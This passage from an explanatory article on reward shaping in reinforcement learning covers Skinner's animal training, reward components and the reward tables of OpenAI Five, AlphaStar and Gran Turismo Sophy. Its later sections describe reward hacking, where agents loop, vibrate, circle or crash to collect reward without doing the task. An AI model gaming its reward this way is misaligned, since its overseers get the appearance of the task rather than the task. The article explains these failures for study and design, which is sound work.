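# Designing rewards to steer reinforcement learning agents, and why hand-built shaping rewards often fail

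## What is a shaping reward, and why do engineers add one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that comes from a rule the designer writes or a second program the designer trains. The learning algorithm makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play chess and Go, robots that walk and grasp, and language models that solve mathematical problems. Reward shaping means adding rewards for progress, or for a preferred way of working, to the reward for the task itself.

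### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step, the agent observes the current state (such as the position on a chessboard), takes an action (a move) and receives a reward, and the environment changes to a new state. One run from start to finish, such as a single game, is an episode. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) defines a policy as a map from each state to a probability for every action. A policy can therefore be partly random, as it usually is early in training.

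The agent does not learn to take the largest immediate reward. It learns to maximise its return, which is the total reward over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less. If R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the rewards at successive steps, the return is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return. The same reward on the twentieth step adds about 0.14, so an agent that could win in either ten or twenty moves gets a higher return by winning in ten. With γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce the return. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over chance events. Changing the reward can change which policy is optimal.

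Language models fit the same scheme, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is one complete response. Developers nearly always set γ to 1, and the reward typically comes once, at the end, for instance when a program compares the final answer with the correct one.

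The task reward represents what the designer wants achieved, such as 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. A shaping reward is an extra reward added to it. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the sum as r′ = r + F, where r is the task reward and F the shaping reward. The agent trains on this sum, but the designer still judges its performance on the task reward alone, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes explicit. The reward model is the function that turns behaviour into a reward number, whether an engineer writes it by hand or trains it on data. For language models, it may be a network trained on people's preferences between answers, a fixed rule such as running a program's tests, or a second language model that grades the first.

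Designers often can't directly measure what they want, so they reward a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually goes along with it. If the aim is a clean street, for example, they might reward a robot for the amount of litter it collects. Sometimes an agent can earn a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. This is called reward hacking, and Devidze gives the example of a cleaning robot that makes more litter so that it can collect it.

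### Why a rare reward is hard to learn from

An agent receives a sparse reward rarely, often only at the end of an episode, and a dense reward at most steps. A sparse reward is the natural way to state many tasks, because people can often recognise success without being able to grade the steps toward it. But if the reward comes only with success, the agent has no reward to learn from until it first succeeds.

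Suppose a task needs 20 correct choices in a row, with 4 actions available each time, and the agent earns a reward only for completing the whole sequence. With this sparse reward, an agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/4)²⁰, or about once in 1.1 trillion tries. At a thousand tries a second, the first success would take 35 years on average. Until then every try earns zero, so the agent can't tell a try that failed at the last choice from one that failed at the first. With a dense reward, the agent earns something for each correct choice. If it keeps any choice that has earned a reward, each choice takes four guesses on average. These guesses add up instead of multiplying, so the whole sequence takes about 80.

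Eighty is a best case, in which the designer already knows the right choice at every step and one reward is enough for the agent to learn each choice. Real learners need many repetitions. The trillion is a worst case, since agents often start out performing better than chance. A language model, in particular, has already learned a great deal from training on text. Still, Yang and colleagues note that the probability of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the chain of reasoning. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps in about 36% of its attempts but 200 steps in only about one attempt in 28,500.

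Even after an agent first succeeds, a single reward at the end of a long run of actions gives the learning algorithm little information about which actions earned it. Devidze treats this as a separate problem of sparse reward, in addition to the long wait during which the agent has nothing to learn from and acts more or less at random.

Sparse rewards have advantages, and some designers prefer them. A chess program that earns reward for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game, whereas one that earns reward only for winning gets nothing for doing that. Yang and colleagues add that a sparse reward lets an agent find methods that nobody foresaw. They cite "Move 37" by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and attribute it to a reward that did not prescribe how to play. Dense rewards take expertise to write, and each extra component is one more thing a policy can exploit. But an agent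 that never wins learns nothing from a reward for winning, so engineers still add intermediate rewards despite the risk.

### From pigeons to program code

Animal trainers met the same problem earlier, and the word "shaping" comes from them. In 1943, while doing wartime research in a Minneapolis flour mill, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and his students tried to teach a pigeon to bowl. Skinner's earlier experiments had used automatic feeders, but this time he worked the feeder switch by hand, according to Pryor's *When B.F. Skinner Discovered Shaping*. He rewarded the bird for looking at the ball, then for touching it, then for pecking it harder. Soon the pigeon was knocking the ball all over the compartment. Skinner wrote that the result "amazed us" (B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11*, 2022).

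Psychologists define shaping as "the differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response" (*Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*). The trainer rewards only the attempts that come closest to the goal, and requires closer attempts as the animal improves. Skinner's 1951 article *How to Teach Animals*, which first used the word in print, explains how to teach a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose. If the dog just sits there, the trainer begins by rewarding any movement. Next the dog earns food for turning toward the cupboard. Once it faces the cupboard most of the time, it earns food only for moving nearer, and then only for bringing its nose closer to the handle. Skinner estimated that even a beginner could complete the lesson in five minutes or less.

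According to Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, Skinner had probably never trained a dog this way when he wrote that. To test his claim, *LOOK* magazine brought him a young Dalmatian called Agnes and asked him to train her to run up the wall. Skinner taped horizontal stripes to the wall and rewarded her for reaching higher and higher ones. Within 20 minutes she was leaping up it. Peterson allows that luck may have helped, because Dalmatians are keen jumpers and the stripes may have given Agnes something to aim at. The session demonstrates the method well, but it is a poor guide to how fast shaping generally works.

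Animal trainers face a problem much like sparse reward. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) observes that a trainer who rewards only the completion of a complicated task may never get to give a reward. In Parr's example, a dog learns to fetch slippers by earning a reward first for going into the closet, then for also going near the slippers, and then for picking them up.

Engineers borrowed the name and much of the idea from Skinner, but they usually don't withdraw the early rewards as he did when the animal advanced. By the end of the cupboard lesson, the dog earns a reward only for touching the handle. That is the task reward, and no earlier reward remains to compete with it. A coded bonus is usually a fixed function that gives the same reward in the millionth episode as in the first, so the agent's optimal policy is whatever earns the most from the task reward and the bonus together.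 If facing the cupboard earns 0.1 per step, and touching the handle earns 1 and ends the episode, then with γ = 1 an agent that stares at the cupboard for 50 steps collects 5, which is more than the reward for touching the handle.

*Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2023) places Skinner's original idea closer to what researchers now call curriculum learning, in which the learner works through a planned series of tasks, usually from easy to hard. An engineer can also copy Skinner more literally by changing or fading the bonus during training. However, the standard mathematical guarantees for shaping assume a fixed shaping function, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* examines which of them still hold when it changes. Timing the changes also takes judgement. Skinner warned that a trainer who withholds food for too long at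 a new stage may lose the earlier response and have to go back and train it again.

Gradually raising the standard for a reward can still reinforce the wrong behavior. The same article describes a busy mother who answers her child only when it raises its voice. Once she gets used to the new level, she answers only louder calls. This teaches the child to shout by the same procedure that taught the dog.

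### Two purposes

An engineer may add a shaping reward to help the agent reach the same best strategy sooner, or to make a different strategy the best one. Both uses look identical in code, since each adds a term F to the task reward, and published definitions often don't distinguish them. Yang and colleagues describe shaping as a way to speed up learning or to bias an agent toward desired behaviour "without substantially altering the optimal policy", yet their examples include rewards for suitable length and for style. A developer who rewards brevity intends to change which policies are optimal, so that a short correct answer scores higher than a long correct one when the task reward alone would score them equally.

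In the children's game "warmer, colder," one child looks for a hidden object while the others call out whether each step takes the child closer to it. The calls help the child learn the hiding place faster, but they don't move the object, so a child who already knew where it was would walk straight to it with or without them.

An added reward or penalty can change which strategy is best, as with a courier who earns a fixed sum for each parcel. The quickest route takes 20 minutes and goes past a school, while another takes 23 minutes and avoids it. The courier's employer prefers the longer route, so it charges the courier for every trip past the school. The charge works only if it is more than three minutes are worth to the courier. Otherwise, the school route is still the best one. The charge doesn't help the courier find a route, since the courier already knows both.

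Some work on reward design separates two purposes, specifying the desired behaviour and speeding up learning. Devidze distinguishes "invariance" (every policy that is optimal under the new reward is also optimal under the task reward) from "informativeness" (the new reward speeds up learning), and rates hand-written rewards for subgoals as informative but not invariant. *Tiered Reward* also separates the two purposes, and proposes a family of rewards meant to serve both in tasks that consist of reaching good states and avoiding bad ones.

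A reward meant as a hint can easily become a goal in itself. An engineer who rewards a soccer-playing agent for touching the ball probably means to help it learn to win, but *Reinforcement Learning* points out that such an agent might learn to touch the ball over and over instead.

So the purposes need different tools. A shaping reward meant as a hint should not change how policies rank. *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls a shaping term "safe" when policies rank in the same order under the combined reward as under the task reward. An arbitrary term can change that order. In the paper's extreme example, the shaping term F is the negative of the task reward r, so the combined reward is always zero and every policy is optimal, even the one that does worst on the task. Potential-based shaping, which rewards only the change in a score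 assigned to each state, provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

That proof would be unhelpful to the courier's employer, because a potential-based charge, however large, would leave the road past the school as the driver's best route. An engineer who wants a different strategy to be optimal has to rewrite the task reward or add a term that changes how the strategies rank. The engineer must then decide how large to make that term and work out which other strategies it makes more attractive.

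## How do engineers build rewards that favour a chosen strategy?

Most shaped rewards combine a few standard parts. Each takes a line or two of code, and the same parts appear in agents that race cars, play strategy games and walk on four legs. Choosing how much reward each part should give is harder, because the agent will give up reward from one part whenever it can gain more from another.

### The building blocks

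The simplest part is a reward for progress. If d(s) is the distance to the goal in state s, a step from s to s′ earns

F = d(s) − d(s′)

A robot that moves from 5 metres away to 4.8 earns 0.2, and it loses 0.2 if it steps back. With γ = 1, walking back and forth therefore earns nothing overall. A reward for being near the goal, such as 1/d(s) at every step, doesn't cancel out in this way, so it encourages the same stalling as the bonus for facing the cupboard. The choice of distance also matters, because inside a building, straight-line distance can reward a robot for pressing itself against the wall nearest the goal. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, measured a racing car's progress along the centre line of the track, so the car earned this reward only for getting further round the circuit.

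Some tasks have stages but no natural distance. An engineer can then pay a bonus the first time the agent completes a stage:

`if has_key and not paid: reward += 0.5; paid = True`

Without the variable `paid`, an agent could drop the key and pick it up again for another 0.5. The agent also needs to observe `paid`, because otherwise picking up the key would sometimes earn 0.5 and sometimes nothing, for no reason the agent can detect.

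A penalty is a negative reward for something the designer wants the agent to avoid, such as F = −c for each collision. It can also grow with severity. Wurman and colleagues charged a car that touched a wall

F = −(seconds in contact) × (speed)²

so a scrape at 200 km/h cost 16 times as much as an equally long one at 50 km/h.

The designer then adds the parts together, each multiplied by a weight:

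r′ = r + w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + …

The weights set the trade-off between outcomes. Suppose a delivery robot receives 1 for each parcel and loses 0.2 for each bump. A route that delivers one more parcel an hour but causes four more bumps is worth taking, because it raises the hourly reward by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. With six more bumps, it lowers the reward by 0.2 and isn't worth taking. The weights determine which route is better, though the designer may never have considered that choice.

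A plain sum has trouble with order. Suppose an office robot should fetch coffee and then deliver it, without stepping on any of the decorations along the way. Reaching the office should earn 1 with coffee and nothing without it, yet the robot's position is the same in both cases. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, handle such tasks with a reward machine, a small chart of stages that records how far the agent has got. It has a finite set of stages, one of them the start, and usually some that end the task. One rule determines which events move the agent from stage to stage, and another gives the reward. The coffee task needs two stages and an end:

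| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Robot reaches the coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |

Any other event leaves the stage unchanged and earns nothing. The robot has to observe the stage as well as its own position, because the right move from a given spot depends on whether it already has the coffee. To encourage the first half of the task, an engineer could set the reward in the top row to 0.2. The robot could earn this reward only once, because it would then have left the stage that offers it. To get the robot to pick up the mail before the coffee, the engineer could add a stage. But the number of stages is finite, so a reward machine can't base rewards on an unlimited count, such as how many times the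 robot has visited a room.

Normally, an agent receives rewards but cannot see the code that computes them. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the learning algorithm the chart itself, so after any step it can calculate what the same step would have earned at another stage and learn from that too. For example, a robot that enters the office without coffee can learn that going there will earn a reward once it has coffee.

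A designer can also withdraw the shaping reward as training goes on, by shrinking its weight:

w(k) = w₀ × max(0, 1 − k/K)

Here k is the number of episodes so far. With K = 10,000, the shaping reward has full weight at the start, half weight after 5,000 episodes and none from episode 10,000, when only the task reward remains. This works if the shaping reward is meant as a hint, but not if the designer wants a lasting preference, because once the weight reaches zero, nothing in the reward favours the designer's strategy over any other that does the task equally well. A fixed timetable also doesn't adjust to how well the agent is doing. In one of Devidze's methods, an expert who already knows the optimal policy redesigns the reward during training to suit the learner's current policy.

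### OpenAI Five

In April 2019, OpenAI Five became the first AI system to beat the world champions at an esports game, Dota 2. Two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the other's main building. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 steps, so a reward for winning comes very late. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists the extra rewards that OpenAI gave during play. Team members who knew the game chose these rewards at the start of the project and made only minor changes later.

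| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Change in the ancient's health, as a share of its maximum | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower of tier 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 2.25, 3, 4.5 or 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Unlocking "mega creeps" (stronger computer-controlled troops) | 4 | Every hero on the team |
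| Gaining the Aegis (an item that revives a dead hero) | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Death of the courier that carries the team's items | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
| Landing the killing blow on an enemy creep | −0.16 | That hero |
| Killing a friendly creep before the enemy can | 0.15 | That hero |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | That hero |
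| Each unit of gold spent on items without using the courier | 0.0006 | That hero |
| Each point of experience gained | 0.002 | That hero |
| Change in health, as a share of the maximum | 2 | That hero |
| Change in mana (the energy for spells), as a share of the maximum | 0.75 | That hero |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | That hero |

The rows overlap, so a single weight can give the wrong impression. OpenAI had no wish to discourage killing enemy heroes, even though the table charges 0.6 for it. A kill brings so much gold and experience that the team deducted something to keep the total in proportion, and the first 100 gold from a kill cancels the deduction. The health reward is not a straight line either. For a hero at a fraction x of full health, it is twice

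(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

By this formula, the last tenth of a hero's health is worth more than four times as much as the first tenth it loses.

OpenAI also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. A barracks starts out worth 6, more than the 5 for a win, but at 30 minutes it is worth only 6 × 0.6³, or about 1.3. Heroes grow far stronger during a game and collect much larger rewards late on. Berner and colleagues explain that without the correction, the learning algorithm would concentrate on the later stages and neglect the opening.

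OpenAI Five learned by self-play, with 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. This creates a risk that both teams could earn high rewards by collecting gold without fighting. To prevent this, OpenAI subtracted the average reward of the five opponents from each hero's reward. If all ten heroes collect the same amount of gold, their net reward for it is zero. The subtraction also gives agents a reason to learn defence, because a team that loses a tier 3 tower loses the 4.5 in reward that the other side gains.

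Another adjustment set how far heroes shared their rewards. If ρᵢ is what hero i earned and ρ̄ is the team's average, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

OpenAI called τ the "team spirit". Suppose one hero earns 1 and its four teammates earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. With τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 0.76 and the others 0.06 each. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. The designers ultimately wanted full sharing, since a hero should sometimes sacrifice itself for the team, but it gives a beginner very unclear feedback because four-fifths of its reward comes from what others did. OpenAI therefore began at 0.3 and raised τ to 1 during training. This is an example of a fading weight in a large system, although only each hero's private share faded, and the payments for gold and towers stayed.

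The lane penalty was the most direct attempt to impose a strategy. Three paths, or lanes, connect the two bases, and at one stage the agents moved as a group of five along a single lane, fighting whoever came and giving up the resources in the other two. OpenAI began assigning each hero to a random subset of lanes and penalising it for leaving them. Early in a game, the penalty for 34 seconds in the wrong lane was larger than the reward for winning. Berner and colleagues later trained agents with and without the assignments and found that the assignments had little benefit.

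OpenAI also ran a small experiment with a reward based only on winning or losing. The agent learned much more slowly than with the shaped reward, but it reached a skill rating of 155. By comparison, a program that OpenAI had scripted by hand rated about 100, and the version that beat the champions rated 254. The agent trained without shaping played the opening less effectively and learned to coordinate fights toward the end. The researchers called the result surprising. Shaping was not strictly necessary for competent play, though a small run can't show whether a win/loss reward would have produced a champion.

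The two runs also differed in their horizon, which is roughly how far ahead rewards still count. The shaped run used 180 seconds, while the win/loss run used an hour. The win/loss run could hardly have used 180 seconds, because discounting would have shrunk a win half an hour away to about 1/22,000 of its value, leaving the agent almost nothing to learn from. With an hour-long horizon, the same win keeps about 61% of its value. In the main project, OpenAI lengthened the horizon from 60 seconds to 840, which lets that win keep about 12%. Winning therefore counted for more relative to immediate rewards as training went on, even with the reward table unchanged.

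### AlphaStar

DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) plays StarCraft II, in which two players build bases and armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Its task reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes why that reward was not enough. An agent that has learned to fight with ground troops will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Random variation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of well-chosen steps needed to use aircraft effectively, so the agent never finds out that they can be worth building.

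DeepMind rewarded its agent, AlphaStar, for following openings that people had used. The team summarised each of 971,000 recorded human games by its build order (the first 20 buildings and units the player made) and a list of everything that appeared during the game. In training, AlphaStar received one of these summaries at random as a target, and a shaping reward that depended on how closely its own game matched. For the build order, DeepMind measured the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. If the target is barracks, factory, starport and the agent builds barracks, starport, the distance is 1 because the agent left out one item. For the overall list, DeepMind counted the entries that differed.

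Each of these rewards was active only 25% of the time, and the target changed from game to game. Because the policy received the target as an input, it could learn many openings rather than an average of them. DeepMind could also steer an agent by holding the target fixed. To test how robust its main agents were, DeepMind trained 17 opponents on hand-picked strategies, such as an early attack with flying units. AlphaStar played its public matches without a target and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

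The shaping reward was only one of several uses of human data. AlphaStar began as a copy of human play, and throughout reinforcement learning it paid a penalty when its action probabilities moved away from those of that first copy. Vinyals and colleagues compared versions in a simplified setting with one map and one match-up:

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
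| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for moving away from the imitator | 1,400 |
| The same, plus targets and the reward for matching them | 1,540 |

Removing the targets and their reward lowered the agent's rating by 140 points, enough for the full version to win about six games in ten against the reduced one. That gain is useful, but the penalty for departing from human play added 380 points. Without any human data, the agent rated below the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent, which scored 418. Because the comparison removes the targets and the reward together, it doesn't isolate the reward's effect. An agent given a human build order but no reward for following it might have gained part of the 140 points.

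### Gran Turismo Sophy

Sony AI faced a different problem with Gran Turismo Sophy, which races cars in a realistic PlayStation game. Speed is easy to measure. Racing also has rules of sportsmanship, and human judges, called stewards, apply them case by case. Wurman and colleagues trained the agent on a sum of eight terms, with weights that they tuned by hand for each track. Before weighting, the terms were:

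| Term | Reward at each step |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or nothing while off course |
| Off course | −(seconds off course) × (speed)² |
| Wall contact | −(seconds in contact) × (speed)² |
| Tyre slip | A penalty that grows with the amount and angle of the slide |
| Passing | Metres gained on each nearby opponent, minus metres lost |
| Any collision | −1, whoever was at fault |
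| Hitting a car from behind | −(difference in velocity)² |
| Unsporting collision | A further −1 |

The first four were enough when the agent drove alone. Within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in the comparison data, and after at least nine more days it beat the best of them on all three tracks. The off-course penalty made the agent's driving cleaner, and agents trained without the penalty set slower lap times.

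Rewarding progress alone was not enough when the agent raced other cars. It learned to follow quick opponents round the track, because following earned plenty of progress reward and overtaking risked a crash. The passing term fixed this by rewarding the agent for gaining ground on cars up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind. It deducted the same amount for losing ground, so a car that gained 30 metres on an opponent and then lost them again earned no net reward from the term. The agent therefore couldn't collect reward by repeatedly letting a rival through and passing it. The deduction also gave the agent a reason to defend its place. OpenAI had obtained both effects by subtracting the opponents' rewards.

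The collision penalty took the most work. The game reports that two cars have touched, but not whose fault it was. The team tried several formulas for assigning blame, but the stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. The final version penalized the agent for every collision, even when another car ran into it. This is unfair to the agent, but it leaves no blame formula to exploit. At Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks, a bigger penalty for all collisions made the agent timid, so the team added an extra penalty there for unsporting collisions. It applied when the agent hit a car from behind or from the side on a straight, or collided in a bend without being hit from behind by an opponent. When the team removed parts of the collision penalties, the agent became notably more aggressive.

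The balance between speed and considerate driving depended on the training opponents and the choice of policy as well as the reward. Agents that trained only against the game's slow built-in drivers became too aggressive, while those that trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive. Even in a long, successful training run, policies differed slightly from one save to the next. The team saved thousands, filtered them by lap time and collisions, put the best through set tests and a tournament, and asked a committee and test drivers to choose. For the race at Sarthe, they used one policy for the crowded first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one after that.

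At the first public event, on 2 July 2021, Sophy won all three time trials, but four leading Japanese players beat four copies of it in the team races by 86 points to 70. At the rematch on 21 October, Sophy won by 104 to 52. Between the two events, the researchers enlarged the network, improved the training and the choice of opponents, and made small changes to the inputs and rewards. Because so much changed at once, the win can't be credited to the new rewards. Sophy also received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

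### Walking robots

Engineers still build rewards this way, and walking robots are a familiar case. The robot usually learns in simulation, where it follows a commanded speed. A typical reward has the form

r = exp(−(v − v*)² / 0.25) − w₁(motor torque)² − w₂(change in action)² − w₃(tilt of the body)²

where v is the robot's speed in metres per second, v* is the commanded speed, and 0.25 is an illustrative setting for how strict the speed term should be. If the command is 1 metre per second, a robot that moves at that speed earns 1 from the first term at each step. At half the speed it earns 0.37, and standing still it earns 0.02.

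A robot might reach the right speed by trotting, hopping or dragging a leg, and the speed term rewards all three equally. The penalties give a higher total reward to smoother gaits that strain the motors less. Designers often add a bonus for the time each foot spends in the air, to discourage shuffling. These terms are meant to change which gait is best, so they should stay in force until training ends, because a gait that would wear out the motors is undesirable however well the robot walks.

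### What the successes share

All three teams judged their agents by measures other than the shaped reward. OpenAI tested each new version against a pool of 83 older agents and updated its skill rating about every two hours, based only on who won. AlphaStar's rating came from wins and losses, first against other agents and then against people online. Sony AI used lap times, race results and the opinions of human drivers. These tests would have exposed an agent that collected gold or passing rewards without winning, provided that someone was checking the right measure.

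All three also relied on people who knew the game well. OpenAI's reward table reflects what experienced players consider good, and a retired competitive driver helped Sony AI pick the racing situations to practise. AlphaStar's targets came from human games, but its designers still had to decide to copy build orders.

It is much harder to tell how much the shaping itself achieved. AlphaStar ranked above 84% of human players from imitating them alone, before reinforcement learning began. According to OpenAI, OpenAI Five started with random settings and learned entirely from self-play, but it played the equivalent of about 45,000 years in ten months. Self-play also supplies opponents that improve along with the agent, which reduces the need for intermediate rewards. Sophy combined its rewards with specially arranged practice and a chosen mix of opponents.

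The examples also favour shaping because they come from projects that succeeded and had the money to keep testing, so they don't show how often similar rewards fail elsewhere. OpenAI's win/loss experiment is the comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of a whole set of shaping rewards, but its discount factor changed along with the reward.

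## How does a shaping reward produce the wrong strategy?

A shaping reward fails when an unintended behaviour earns a higher return than the intended one. Many of the best-known failures take only a few lines of arithmetic to explain.

### Bonuses the agent can collect again and again

In a simple example, an agent can step forward or back along a straight line with a goal at the end. Each step gives a reward of −1, to encourage speed, and each step toward the goal adds 3. A step forward therefore nets 2 and a step back nets −1, so one of each returns the agent to where it started with a gain of 1. If the goal is 10 steps away and gives a reward of 100, walking straight there yields 10 × 2 + 100 = 120 and ends the episode. An agent that shuttles back and forth matches that total after 240 steps and can keep going. With γ = 1 and no time limit, no finite reward at the goal makes finishing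 the better choice. With a limit of 1,000 steps and an agent that can observe the time, the best policy is to shuttle for 990 steps and then walk to the goal, for a total of 615.

Discounting stops the profit from growing without limit. With γ = 0.99, shuttling for ever on this line is worth about 51 and walking to the goal about 110, so finishing wins again. A smaller prize or a longer route can reverse the result. Suppose a bonus of 1 comes round every 10 steps, while the goal is 50 steps away and worth 10:

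value of the bonuses = 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + 0.99³⁰ + … = 0.99¹⁰ / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 9.5

value of the goal = 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 6.1

The agent gets more reward by ignoring the goal. To change that, the designer would have to raise the reward for reaching the goal to about 15.6 or start the agent within five steps of the goal.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that the reward function rewarded this behaviour. A bicycle can't reverse, so the agent has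 to circle around to approach the goal again. On a circle of radius 30 metres, with the goal far away, half of each lap brings the bicycle 60 metres closer and the other half takes it 60 metres back. The agent is rewarded for the 60 metres of approach on every lap and loses nothing for the return.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) discusses a real case of the soccer agent rewarded for touching the ball. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), the agent learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly, with each vibration counting as a new touch. If a touch earned 0.01 and a win earned 1, an agent that made five touches a second would earn as much as a win every 20 seconds without playing soccer. Ng and colleagues trace well-known "bugs" of this kind to rewards that lack the potential-based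 form, which takes back the reward for progress when the agent undoes that progress.

The problem is still common. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) trained agents on the opening of Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player explores a map and trains creatures to fight. In early tests, an agent would pace between two tiles to collect small rewards for movement. They then added penalties for returning to the same tile and for repeating the same actions. They counted an episode as containing a loop if the agent visited one position more than ten times or set off a detector for repeated actions more than 20 times. Loops occurred in 41.2% of 1,000 episodes before the change and in 4.7% of episodes afterwards.

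That drop overstates the improvement somewhat, because the penalties target almost the same behaviour that defines a loop. An agent that wandered uselessly over a wider area would also have lowered the figure. The penalties were at first so large that they outweighed the positive rewards and training collapsed, so Mudireddy and Patibandla had to cut them roughly tenfold.

An agent can also settle into this kind of behaviour when the reward doesn't favour it. *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016) describes a striker in simulated soccer that earned small rewards for dribbling and for moving to the ball. It ended up standing on the ball and scored 1.7 goals on average. Another agent, trained under the same rewards with a method that required a minimum average return, scored 74. The first striker's average reward was −0.3, well below the second agent's, so standing on the ball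 wasn't the best policy even by the shaped reward. The striker had stopped learning too early, rather than finding a loophole as the vibrating soccer agent had.

### Penalties that make quitting the best choice

A designer who wants the agent to finish quickly might give it a reward of −1 per step. If the task takes 50 steps and completing it earns 20, success returns 20 − 50 = −30. If crashing gives a reward of −10 and ends the episode at once, the agent gets a higher return by crashing than by completing the task.

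The best strategy depends on the agent's skill as well as on the reward. An agent that could finish in 25 steps would earn −5 and should carry on, while at 30 steps finishing and crashing earn the same. A beginner may therefore be right to crash on a task that an expert should finish. Once it crashes every time, it stops practicing the rest of the task and may never become fast enough to earn more by finishing.

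Something like this seems to have happened in a wolf-and-sheep game that went viral in China. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, which translates a Chinese article about it, lists the rewards: 10 for catching a sheep, −1 for hitting a rock and −0.1 for each second of delay. After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolf was running into a rock to end its life. Yet for a competent hunter these numbers look reasonable. A 20-second chase costs 2, so it beats an immediate crash as long as the wolf has more than a 10% chance of catching a sheep:

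10p − 2 > −1, so p > 0.1

A wolf that had barely learned to steer could easily have fallen below that.

Adding a fixed amount to the reward at each step changes how policies rank whenever the agent can affect the length of the episode. If every episode lasted 50 steps, subtracting 1 per step would lower every policy's total by 50 and leave the ranking unchanged. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) observe in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that when episodes can end early, an agent with negative rewards will try to finish as quickly as possible. A positive amount encourages the agent to prolong the episode. They note that a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in the video game Breakout, where surviving and scoring go together. In a maze, the same reward would give the agent a reason to stay away from the exit.

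A penalty that is too small leaves the agent idle instead. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) collects solutions from a contest to make a simulated person with an artificial leg walk at a requested speed. The contest's own reward penalized not moving so lightly that one team's agents stood still. The team multiplied this penalty by eight, up to a limit of 12, so that standing still would score slightly below zero while walking at the right speed earned 10 per step. It then added penalties for stiff knees, crossed legs and facing the wrong way. These were capped at a total of 9, so even a very awkward step at the right speed earned at least 1. Without such a limit, the style penalties could have made walking score lower than falling over. The team had also tried bonuses for good style, but the agent pursued these "fake rewards" instead.

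### Subgoals the agent can meet without doing the task

Giving a bonus only once prevents shuttling, but the bonus may still reward something that doesn't lead to the goal. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a grid world in which an agent needs an axe to hunt. Given a one-time reward for picking up the axe, the agent picked it up and then did nothing further. A distance-based reward in the same study did no better, and the agent got stuck in the corners of the grid.

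Stacking toy bricks offers more ways to go wrong. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and place it on another within 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps. A reward for success alone taught the arm nothing, so the team rewarded the stages along the way:

| Stage | Reward per step |
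|---|---|
| Moving the fingers toward the first brick | Rises from 0 to 0.125 |
| Fingers around the first brick | 0.125 |
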